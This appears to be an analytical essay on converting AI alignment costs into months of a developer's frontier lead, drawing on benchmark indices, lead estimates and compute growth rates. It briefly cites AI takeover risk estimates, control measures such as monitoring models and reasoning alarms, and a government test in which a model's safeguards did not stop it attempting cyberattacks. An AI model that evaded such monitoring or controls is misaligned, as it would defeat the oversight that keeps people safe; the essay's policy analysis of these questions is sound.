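# Converting AI alignment costs into months of frontier lead time

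## Safety costs, leads and the problem of comparing them

To make an AI system safe, a developer may spend computing power on monitoring, accept a model that performs a little worse, or hold a system back while its researchers work on a problem they have found. A developer that is ahead of its rivals can do some of this and stay ahead. How much it can do depends on the size of its lead, which people in the field usually quote in months. The developer can adopt a safety measure and keep first place only if the measure delays it by less than its lead.

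If L is the lead in months and D is the delay in months, the condition is D < L. The leader keeps a lead of L − D months, and the delay from any further measure comes out of that remainder. Meeting the condition means little by itself, because a useless safety measure can meet it, and so can one that leaves the leader only a day ahead.

D is rarely given in months. Suppose a developer has a four-month lead and is considering a safety measure with a 20% compute overhead, meaning that it takes 20% more computing power to reach any given level of capability. The overhead can't be compared directly with the lead, because one is a ratio and the other is a length of time. To compare them, we need to know how fast the developer's computing power grows. If it grows by 20% a month (an invented rate), the developer makes up the overhead in one month and keeps three months of its lead. If it grows by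 20% a year, making up the overhead takes twelve months, and the rival reaches each new level of capability eight months before the former leader does.

Such calculations often use three terms. The *frontier* is the most capable AI systems at a given date. Developers use some models internally for months before releasing them, so outsiders can often track only the *public frontier*, which covers released systems. A *lead* is how far ahead, in time, the developer at the frontier is of the next one. Different ways of measuring it can give quite different results. *Effective compute* is physical computing power multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. A developer with twice its rival's chips, and with training methods that need a third of the computation for the same result, has six times the rival's effective compute. Safety work can reduce either factor, by occupying chips or by ruling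 out an efficient training method that the developer considers too risky.

### The alignment tax

The cost of safety is usually called the *alignment tax*, or sometimes the safety tax. It is any extra cost of making an AI system aligned, compared with building an equally capable system without that effort. An aligned system is, roughly, one that robustly tries to do what the people responsible for it want. Wiktionary traces *alignment tax* to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the cost he would incur "if I insist on alignment".

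Wiktionary's definition of "alignment tax" covers only lost capability. That is too narrow for a leader, whose lead also shrinks when it spends compute or time on alignment. In *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for this research, markovial also counts money, developer time and extra compute along with reduced performance.

If the alignment tax is zero, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one and takes no more time or resources to build, so nobody has a reason to build the unaligned one. At the other extreme, the tax is prohibitive. AISafety.info's *What is an alignment tax?* describes this case as an aligned system that would need endless development time or infinite compute, or would be useless. Neither extreme requires any conversion, since zero is zero in every unit and an endless delay exceeds every lead. Almost everyone expects the actual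 tax to fall somewhere between, where comparing it with a lead requires a common unit.

The tax may also change as AI improves. *Safety tax functions*, an essay on the EA Forum's version of the idea, contrasts problems that people solve once, such as lossy signals, which error-correcting codes fixed, with problems like computer security, where each advance in the technology makes new attacks possible. The required tax may rise to a peak as capability increases, then settle at a lower level. The peak matters most to a leader, because a lead that covers the average tax can still run out when the tax is highest. The essay predicts that the peak for AI will come when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent.

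That essay proposes measuring both safety and capability work by their inputs, in dollars or researcher-months. This works well for dividing up a budget, but the total does not determine how long a delay would be. Twelve researcher-months may be one person working for a year or twelve people working for a month, and a rival would make much more progress in a year than in a month.

### Three taxes and three kinds of competitiveness

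Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, split the alignment tax into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A *performance tax* is a drop in what the model can do, compared with an unaligned baseline. A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, including researchers' time, compute and payments to the people who rate its answers. A *time-to-deployment tax* is the calendar time it takes to make a pretrained model aligned enough to release. A pretrained model has learned from a large body of text but has had no further training in how to behave.

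Leike's main example was InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training its GPT-3 model further on human feedback. The first version did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of question answering and translation, but OpenAI recovered most of the loss by mixing the original kind of training data back in. Leike roughly guessed that the total development cost was 5–20% of GPT-3's. Going from a pretrained model to an aligned one took about nine months the first time and about three by the time he was writing. The tax was negative in one respect, since people in OpenAI's evaluations preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of a GPT-3 base model with 175 billion.

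So a single project yielded a loss in test scores, a share of a budget, a number of months and a gain. Only the months look directly comparable with a lead, but some of that time may not count as an alignment tax. The tax is the *extra* time compared with a rival who skips the work, and a rival selling a product could not have skipped all of it, because customers find pretrained models hard to use. Nine months is therefore better read as an upper limit on the delay that alignment caused.

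In *Three kinds of competitiveness* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had described the same costs by comparing a system with its rivals. He calls a system performance-competitive if it does the relevant tasks about as well as its rivals, cost-competitive if it is no more expensive to build and operate, and date-competitive if its makers can have it ready as soon as the others or not much later.

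| Leike's tax | What the developer gives up | Kokotajlo's competitiveness that suffers |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Capability on some tasks | Performance, or cost if the developer buys the capability back with extra compute |
| Development | Compute, money, researchers' effort | Cost, or date if the chips and staff come off the main project |
| Time to deployment | Calendar time before release | Date |

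The second entries in the right-hand column make a conversion possible. A developer can often trade a loss of performance for a higher running cost, and Leike suggested measuring the performance tax by the extra compute a model needs when it is used. For a leader counting in months, every tax matters because of the delay it eventually causes. A development tax may cause no delay if it takes money that the company can easily raise, but the same tax pushes back the next model if it uses scarce chips or researchers.

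That delay cannot be inferred from cost alone, however. In a comment on *Three kinds of competitiveness*, Kokotajlo argued for keeping cost and date separate because they vary independently between safety schemes and may even be slightly negatively correlated. A well-developed scheme may be expensive to run but quick to adopt, while a cheap one may still need more research.

The kind of competitiveness that decides the outcome depends on how AI develops. Kokotajlo illustrated this with several scenarios, which he did not present as the most likely ones. In one, a single system passes a threshold and then improves so fast that its owner gains a decisive advantage. A project whose system is twice as capable and half the price, but arrives 100 days later, loses. A developer that began with a four-month lead could absorb that delay with about three weeks to spare. In another scenario, the economy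 fills with AI systems over several decades, and the arrival date matters little compared with price and quality. In a third, powerful factions are in a drawn-out struggle, where the quality of their AI advisers decides who wins and the advisers' price is secondary. Months of lead are therefore a suitable unit for a fast transition but a poor one for a slow transition, where a permanent 10% handicap may do more harm than a year's delay.

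Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use a model over the internet can easily switch suppliers. He was much less concerned about the tax when the AI is doing alignment research inside the company. If that research would cost 1% as much as developing the next system, a 1,000% tax raises it to only 11%. But he said the tax must not grow much from one generation of systems to the next, or it will compound.

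A percentage therefore means little unless we know what it is a percentage of. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* applies this to the common objection that any developer using compute-heavy safety measures will lose out to one that does not. The objection assumes that the developer applies these measures to everything its systems do. If it reserves them for the tasks that could end in catastrophe, which make up fewer than 1% of the total, the average overhead stays small. For example, a measure that multiplies a task's compute by eleven, applied to 1% of the work, adds 10% to total compute. The saving in time may be smaller than the saving in compute, since everything else may have to wait for the few tasks that the measure slows down.

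### Why it matters whether a leader can afford care

Leopold Aschenbrenner's well-known case for having one developer, or one country, clearly ahead rests on this comparison. "Every month of lead will matter for safety too," he wrote in *The free world must prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that in a tight race both sides abandon caution for fear that the other will reach superintelligence first, whereas a comfortable lead leaves a margin for error. The argument holds only if the leader can *spend* its lead, which means slowing or pausing capability work for safety while still ahead, and if the lead is long enough. If adequate precautions take longer than the lead lasts, being ahead only determines who takes the risk first.

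*Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a paper, co-written by Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, that formally models much the same dilemma. In the model, competing developers divide their spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines their position relative to rivals.

People disagree widely about how much lead a project needs to take adequate care. In *Aligning adds time*, Yudkowsky (2017) proposed that a careful project would need at least 50% more time than one that cut every corner, or two years more, whichever is less, even if both had the same ideas and similar computing resources. If so, a leader with four months in hand has time to be careful only if cutting every corner would take it less than eight months. Yudkowsky's evidence comes mostly from other kinds of engineering: space probes that nobody can repair after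 launch, secure operating systems, and NASA software written at 100 times the usual cost per line. These examples make it plausible that alignment is expensive. They are weaker evidence about how long it takes, and the NASA figure is a cost, so we can't reliably infer a delay from it.

In 2017, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a list of possible delays called *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. It describes a hypothetical team that could have a self-improving system within a year if it were reckless. In one example, the team wants alarms for certain kinds of reasoning but finds the system too opaque to attach them to. In another, it decides to rebuild the system in separable parts, which takes many months. Soares later warned readers against treating the list as representative. According to an accompanying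 note, a safety-conscious group would need to hope for a lead of more than a year.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts plans by how much time they leave for safety work. Plan A has strong international cooperation and ten years. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years, and in Plan C, a leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months. Greenblatt's estimates of the risk of AI takeover range from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. Even the longest lead in Plan C is shorter than the year that Soares calls for in his note. If Soares is right, a company's own lead is not enough, however responsibly the company spends it.

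Others would rather not depend on the lead. Rob Bensinger, in his *Response to Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness*, pointed out that the US government could do everything Aschenbrenner asks and still fail if superintelligence needed less compute than expected and the lead was too short. A July 2026 report, covered in Axios' *First look* (2026), calls for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, with development spread over perhaps a decade. When rivals accept the same delay, the distance between them need not shrink. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, wants to push the tax to zero or below. He argues that, with frontier developers now in several countries, safety techniques have to be good enough to become a competitive advantage.

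The cost of alignment looks unlikely to fall to zero soon. According to *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), alignment needs much more compute and repeated rounds of experiments rather than one clever idea, and AI assistance will not remove that need. This work uses the same chips and researchers that a leader needs to stay ahead, so a leader without an agreement to rely on has to work out how many months of its lead the work would take.

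If a safety measure multiplies the compute needed by some factor, the delay is the time the developer's effective compute takes to grow by that factor. If the measure makes the model less capable, the delay is the time ordinary progress takes to recover the lost capability. Lost research time is already in calendar units, but a pause delays the developer by at most its own length, while a measure that slows research keeps adding to the delay for as long as it stays in force.

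## What a lead of so many months measures

"Five months ahead" can mean two lengths of time, and some published figures for a lead are not lengths of time. Suppose the leader's best model scores 160 on some capability scale and the follower's scores 152. The *capability gap* is 8 points. If the leader's models first reached 152 five months ago, the *backward-looking lead* is five months. If the follower improves by one point a month, it will need eight months to reach 160, so the *forward-looking lead* is eight months.

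The blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes the backward-looking lead from the forward-looking lead in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* People usually mean the backward-looking one, because the forward-looking one is a forecast that depends on guesses about the follower's compute, talent and future pace. If the capability gap is G points, the backward-looking lead is G divided by the speed at which the leader climbed those points, and the forward-looking lead is G divided by the speed at which the follower will climb them. The two leads are equal only if these speeds are equal. In the example, the leader climbed 1.6 points a month and the follower climbs 1.

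The forward-looking lead is how long a leader would stay in first place if it stopped at its present level. This is the more useful figure for a developer considering a pause, but nearly all published estimates are backward-looking.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Many of the estimates in months come from one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test tasks, measures progress poorly over several years, because early models fail nearly every task and later ones pass nearly all of them. Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks. When the same models have scores on two benchmarks, those scores show which benchmark is harder, and a chain of such overlaps connects the tests of 2023 with those of 2026.

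Each model gets one number, its capability C. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty d, which is the capability a model needs to score 50%, and a slope s, which describes how steeply scores rise around that point. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − d)))

and Epoch AI fits all these numbers together, so that the expected scores come as close as possible to the observed ones. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 scores 50%, a model at 160 scores 88%, and a model at 170 scores 98%. The same ten-point step in capability adds 38 percentage points in the middle of the range and only 10 near the top.

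For each benchmark, Epoch AI takes a model's best result across settings such as the amount of thinking time, and drops any model with fewer than four benchmark results. It set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. The units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When the index came out, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's *time horizon*, the time a human would need for tasks the model completes half the time.

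To convert points into months, we need to know how fast the frontier is advancing. Epoch AI finds that it has risen at a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that the pace increased in April 2024, from about 8 points a year to about 15. At 14 or 15 points a year, one point equals about three and a half weeks.

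A model's score can change after its release because Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in. In its data from late May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 151.6. In a later list that runs into August, they scored 161.7 and 151.0. Neither model had changed, but the gap between them grew from under 8 points to nearly 11, which adds two and a half months to the measured lead. The gap probably grew because Epoch AI had added a batch of new benchmarks in between.

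The later list also contains a real case in which the two leads differed. OpenAI released GPT-5, which scored 150.0, on 7 August 2025. The best Chinese model at the time, one of Alibaba's Qwen3 series, scored 144.8, about 5 points lower. The frontier had passed 144.8 on 16 April with OpenAI's o3, so the backward-looking lead was a little under four months. The first Chinese model to reach 150 was Z.ai's GLM-5.1, on 7 April 2026, so the forward-looking lead was eight months. The backward-looking figure would have underestimated the time China needed to match GPT-5 by a factor of two.

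### Four months or six

In *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI compared open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which stay on their developers' servers. Their procedure had four steps.

1. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, they took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far.
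2. They went back through the record of frontier models to find the most recent date on which the best model in existence was not significantly better than this one.
3. They counted the days since that date.
4. They averaged the result over all the days.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding what counts as "not significantly better", because an ECI score is an estimate, and slightly different data would have produced a slightly different score. To see how much this matters, Edwards and Emberson used a *bootstrap*. They drew benchmark scores at random from the full set, with replacement, so that some scores came up several times and others not at all. They then refitted the index to the new set, and repeated the process many times. If the open model beat the older frontier model in at least 5% of the refitted versions, they counted the open model as having plausibly caught up.

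The average lag was four months. It rose to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. The average capability gap, which doesn't require this kind of matching, was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11.

We can check these results against the trend. At 15 points a year, the frontier covers 8 points in 8 ÷ 15 × 12 = 6.4 months. This fits the six-month figure well enough, given that the frontier moves in steps, but it doesn't fit the four-month figure, which would require 24 points a year. The difference comes from the 5% rule, which favors the follower. The frontier gains about 5 points in four months, so the rule in effect leaves out about 3 of the 8 points separating the open models from the frontier.

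For example, on 28 May, the last day of the comparison, the best open model was Kimi K2.6, at 151.6. The frontier had passed that score a little over six months earlier, on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro. But if Kimi K2.6 counts as level with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored 2.6 points more, the lag is under four months, because it starts on 5 February 2026, when GPT-5.3 Codex replaced GPT-5.2 Pro at the top.

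Both numbers are correct, but they measure slightly different things. Six months is the better central estimate, while four is closer to the smallest lag consistent with the data, so a cautious leader might prefer it. Combining the 8 points with the four months would wrongly imply that the frontier moves at 2 points a month, and would understate the lead time lost to any drop in capability by over a third.

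In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag of open models since 2023 at three to three and a half months (90% interval 1.1 to 5.3) and the gap at 7 points. The later estimate is about a month longer, but this doesn't show that the lead grew, because the two were measured differently. The October comparison averaged over levels of capability instead of days. For each score, it measured how long open models took to reach it after closed models did, which is a forward-looking lead measured after the fact. It also covered a period in which the gap sometimes closed completely. In mid-2024, Meta's open model Llama 3.1-405B rated level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

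### The United States and China

According to Epoch AI, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. It reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4. Epoch AI measured the lead on each day by looking back to when American models had reached the level Chinese models were at that day, and it counted two models as level if their scores were within one point of each other.

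This comparison involves many of the same models as the October one, because nearly all the leading Chinese models were open-weight and the frontier American ones were closed. The lag is about twice as long, but some of the difference arises because a one-point allowance is often stricter than a test of statistical significance, and some because Llama was open but not Chinese.

In May 2026, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated from its own tests that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model from the previous month, was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI uses a simpler relative of the ECI formula, which treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives equal weight to five domains: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's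 odds of solving a given task were more than ten times as high.

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the same model looked only about two months behind, so the apparent lead can change by six months depending on who picks the tests. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, and two of them were not public, so a developer could not easily have tuned a model to them. On one of the non-public benchmarks, PortBench, which involves rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the public mathematics tests, the two models were within a few points of each other.

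The ECI supports CAISI's result here. It puts DeepSeek V4 Pro at 149.2, a level the frontier passed in August 2025, eight and a half months before the model came out. The two measures agree about as well on the next model CAISI evaluated. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, rates the June model's overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, a lag of about six months. The ECI gives just under seven. On cyber tasks, CAISI matched GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, only four months earlier. Z.ai had placed the model's coding between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which came out in April and May, but it was significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CAISI's own software test, which no model could have seen in training.

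### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and within days published estimates of the American lead ranged from almost nothing to about six months. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in front-end coding, after people in Washington had taken comfort in estimates of a six- to 12-month lead. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that China had caught up, and Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* estimated the remaining lead at a couple of weeks. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thought the lead had shrunk from a debated six to nine months to perhaps three to five.

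The essay by scaling01 applies two scales to the same model, Kimi K3. The model was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Index, a popular ranking, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. The ranking gives 58% of its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 is strong, and doesn't adjust for how hard each benchmark is. In the essay, scaling01 treats the ranking as a measure of everyday usefulness, which seems fair. For a leader worried about the most dangerous capabilities, the ECI is the better guide, though still a rough one because it is a general index.

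The lag is given as a range of 4.4 to 5.3 months because no frontier model had exactly Kimi K3's score. Kimi K3 scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which came out on 5 February, and lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March. When scaling01 measured the distance between trend lines drawn through each country's best models, the lag was 6.1 months.

The essay also tries to estimate the forward-looking lead, using Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April for a limited group of users. Moonshot's own trend reaches that model's level in late December 2026, 8.6 months after the announcement, and the trend for China as a whole reaches it in March 2027, after 11 months. As with GPT-5, the forward-looking lead is roughly twice the backward-looking one. But these estimates extrapolate from few points, and a follower's pace can change abruptly. The best Chinese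 score rose by about 6 points in the eight months before GLM-5.1, then by about 6 more in the 14 weeks from GLM-5.1 to Kimi K3.

Government testers found a larger gap in cyber capabilities. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American test of whether models could turn 41 known software flaws into working attacks. The most capable models gained full control of the target in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The evaluators did not convert these results into months. The British institute had previously estimated that open models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to the news site The Decoder.

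Other figures from these months give the gap as a percentage. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) summarises Bloomberg Intelligence research that put the Chinese shortfall in performance at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10–15% over the previous 12 months. By October the figure was around 3%, according to *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper. These are gaps in capability, and they can shrink while the lead in months stays the same. On the invented benchmark above, a model at 160 is 10 percentage points behind a model at 170, and a model at 170 is less than 2 percentage points behind a model at 180. In both cases the follower is eight months behind at the current pace.

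The latest estimate points the other way. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). This is a warning about the future, not a measurement. A future lead is hard to estimate because a follower that learns from the leader's outputs will slow down if it loses access to them.

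### Leads between companies

A company uses up its own lead, so its gap to the next company may matter more to it than the gap to China. The table compares companies as of 31 July 2026, using scores from Epoch AI. The fourth column shows each company's gap to Claude Fable 5, the top model on that day, divided by the trend of 14 points a year. The last column shows the number of months since a frontier model first beat the company's best score.

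| Company | Best released model | ECI score | Months behind, by trend | Months since the frontier passed that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 154.6 | 6.7 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731 | 154.4 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.1 | 154.3 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
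| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 153.9 | 7.4 | 7.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.6 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI were effectively tied. Their scores differed by less than one point, and the 90% interval around each score is about 6 points wide. A Chinese company came third, well ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

The figures also depend a good deal on when they are measured. A company's lag grows by a month every month between releases, then drops on the day it releases a better model. Two days after the date of the table, Alibaba released Qwen 3.8 Max, which scored 156.4, and its lag by trend fell from 7.7 months to 5.2. In the last column, five companies have the same lag of 7.6 months because OpenAI's release of GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 moved the frontier past all of their scores at once. A trend line smooths out these jumps, which is why scaling01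 prefers it, but it also hides a real change of pace until several more models have confirmed it.

People also use "lead" to mean the time a model spends in first place. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest ECI score for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, was a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top model has changed 17 times since February 2024, and a typical model stays there for about seven weeks.

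This overstates how often the leading *company* changes, since a company often displaces its own model. Four OpenAI models in a row held first place from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, each for less than two months. A company can also stay in first place for a long time with only a small lead. On 5 February, OpenAI's new GPT-5.3 Codex was 1.2 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released on the same day. That gap is about one month of progress, so OpenAI's six months in first place did not amount to a six-month lead.

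### Models that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI may not have been ahead during all of that run. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, according to the document Anthropic published with the model. scaling01 estimates the model's ECI score at 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166, when the public frontier was at about 156, a difference of around four months of progress. The public got a model of similar strength three and a half months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. In the meantime, selected partners had been using Mythos Preview to find and fix security flaws in their software, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

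So in late February, an outsider who knew everything about every released model would have named the wrong leader, or at least could not have known who was ahead. We can't tell how large Anthropic's internal lead was, because OpenAI and Google also had unreleased models, and the February version of Mythos Preview may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced in April.

The direction of the error is clearer for the comparison of open and closed models. Epoch AI gives two reasons why its four-month estimate may be too low. Leading closed developers sometimes hold back their best models for safety or business reasons, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public ones. scaling01 suggests that the more thorough safety testing at American companies could add another month.

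If a leader tests a finished model for a month before releasing it, its public lead is a month shorter than it would otherwise be. The measured lead already reflects that delay, so subtracting the month again for safety testing would count it twice. But a company that keeps training new models while it tests the old one loses no time internally, and its public lead understates its internal lead.

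### Which rival counts

The table has eight possible leads for Anthropic, from under one month to about nine, and the right choice depends on what the other companies would do. If OpenAI, the nearest rival, would not take a given safety measure, Anthropic's public lead alone would allow almost none of the delay. That lead is far shorter than the two to nine months a leading company could use under Greenblatt's Plan C.

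If OpenAI would accept the same delay, the lead that matters is the one over the nearest company that would not. If that company is Moonshot, the usable lead is four to five months. There is some evidence that Moonshot is the less careful company. In their joint evaluation, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop attacks. But refusing harmful requests is different from keeping a powerful system under control, and the ECI measures neither. Which companies would skip a particular precaution is mostly a matter of judgement, and the answer can change the usable lead more than any refinement of the index.

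A government would measure its lead over the nearest rival country. In July 2026 the United States had the same lead of four to five months by this measure, because Moonshot was also the leading Chinese company. If Anthropic alone slows down, OpenAI takes first place within weeks and the American lead over China hardly changes. To use the national lead for safety, all the American companies ahead of Moonshot (two in July) would have to slow down together.

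## Converting extra compute into months

A safety measure can increase the compute needed to train a model to a given capability. It can also increase the compute needed to serve users, if a second model checks the first one's answers. And it can take chips away from research experiments, the many smaller runs in which a developer tries out ideas for its next model.

These uses compete for the same chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between serving its products and research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development compute went into experiments rather than final training runs. An overhead in training or serving causes a *fixed shift*, which puts the developer a constant number of months behind where it would otherwise have been. Taking compute away from experiments slows research,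 so the number of months lost keeps growing and a different conversion is needed.

### The formula

Suppose a resource grows by a factor g every year, so that after m months the developer has g^(m/12) times as much of it as today. A measure with an overhead t (0.2 for 20%) multiplies the amount the developer needs by 1 + t. With the measure in place, the developer can do what it could have done today without it once g^(m/12) = 1 + t. Solving for m gives the delay D in months:

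D = 12 × ln(1 + t) / ln(g)

An overhead of 100% doubles the compute needed, so it delays a project by exactly one doubling time. If compute quadruples every year, it doubles every six months, so the delay is six months. A 20% overhead causes a delay of about a quarter of a doubling time, or 1.6 months at this rate. The delay grows more slowly than the overhead. A 1,000% overhead is 50 times as large as a 20% overhead, but the delay, 21 months, is only 13 times as long.

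The delay stays constant from year to year as long as the overhead is a fixed percentage, and it grows if that percentage rises with each generation of models. A developer that drops the measure gets the months back once it has moved the chips to other work.

This is the long-run delay, and the first delay can be shorter. A developer whose training run needs 20% more compute can start on time and train for longer instead of waiting for new chips. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites outside estimates that the largest runs take three to four months. Suppose a run normally takes three and a half months, and the chips available for it quadruple every year. With the 20% overhead, the first model is 0.6 months late. If the next run has to wait for the same chips, the second model is 0.9 months late and the third 1.1. The delay keeps increasing but never exceeds the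 1.6 months that the formula gives, because the stock of chips keeps growing.

### How fast the resources grow

Epoch AI's figures for 2026 include three different growth rates. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell 13-fold a year. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*.

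The closest match for a training overhead is the compute used in the largest training runs. Epoch AI finds that this compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four- to sixfold, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same central figure.

The growth of effective compute is this rate multiplied by the yearly gain from better algorithms and data. That gain is very uncertain. The safety report puts it at twofold to sixfold, citing a 2024 study. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain AI, found published estimates from threefold to 60-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold, and says the guess might change from one day to the next.

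The table applies the formula to these rates, and to OpenAI's own stock of compute, which quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025.

| Resource | Growth per year | Delay from a 20% overhead | Delay from a 100% overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 2.4 months | 9.1 months |
| OpenAI's computing power | 4× | 1.6 months | 6.0 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6× | 1.4 months | 5.5 months |
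| Compute in the largest training runs | 5× | 1.4 months | 5.2 months |
| Cost of a given benchmark score (falling) | 13× | 0.9 months | 3.2 months |
| Effective compute, if algorithms and data improve 3× | 15× | 0.8 months | 3.1 months |
| Effective compute, if algorithms and data improve 10× | 50× | 0.6 months | 2.1 months |

Uncertainty about algorithmic progress has a limited effect on the delay because the formula takes the logarithm of the growth rate. If algorithms and data improve twofold a year, effective compute grows tenfold and a 100% overhead causes a delay of 3.6 months. If they improve 50-fold, effective compute grows 250-fold and the same overhead causes a delay of 1.5 months. A 25-fold difference in the rate of improvement therefore changes the delay by a factor of only 2.4.

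The growth of physical compute may be slowing. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicted that training compute would grow about 3.5-fold a year, partly because some of the earlier growth came from longer training runs, which developers can't keep lengthening. It put the gain from algorithms at about 4.5-fold a year. Together, these multiply effective compute about 16-fold a year, and at that rate a 100% overhead sets a developer back about three months.

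### Which resource is scarce

The same 20% overhead converts to between 0.6 and 2.4 months, depending on the row. The right row is the one for the resource the developer would run out of first. For a company that has a fixed budget but no trouble finding chips to rent, the relevant rate is how fast prices are falling. For a company that has plenty of money but can't get chips any faster, it is how fast the company's own stock of chips is growing.

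An overhead requires money but no extra time if the developer can buy the additional compute without giving up anything else it would have done with those chips. This is plausible. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they could outbid other users for more. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center owned by its rival xAI, with the computing power of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Anthropic had the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million H100s at the end of 2025, so Colossus 1 could have covered a 25% overhead on everything Anthropic was running then.

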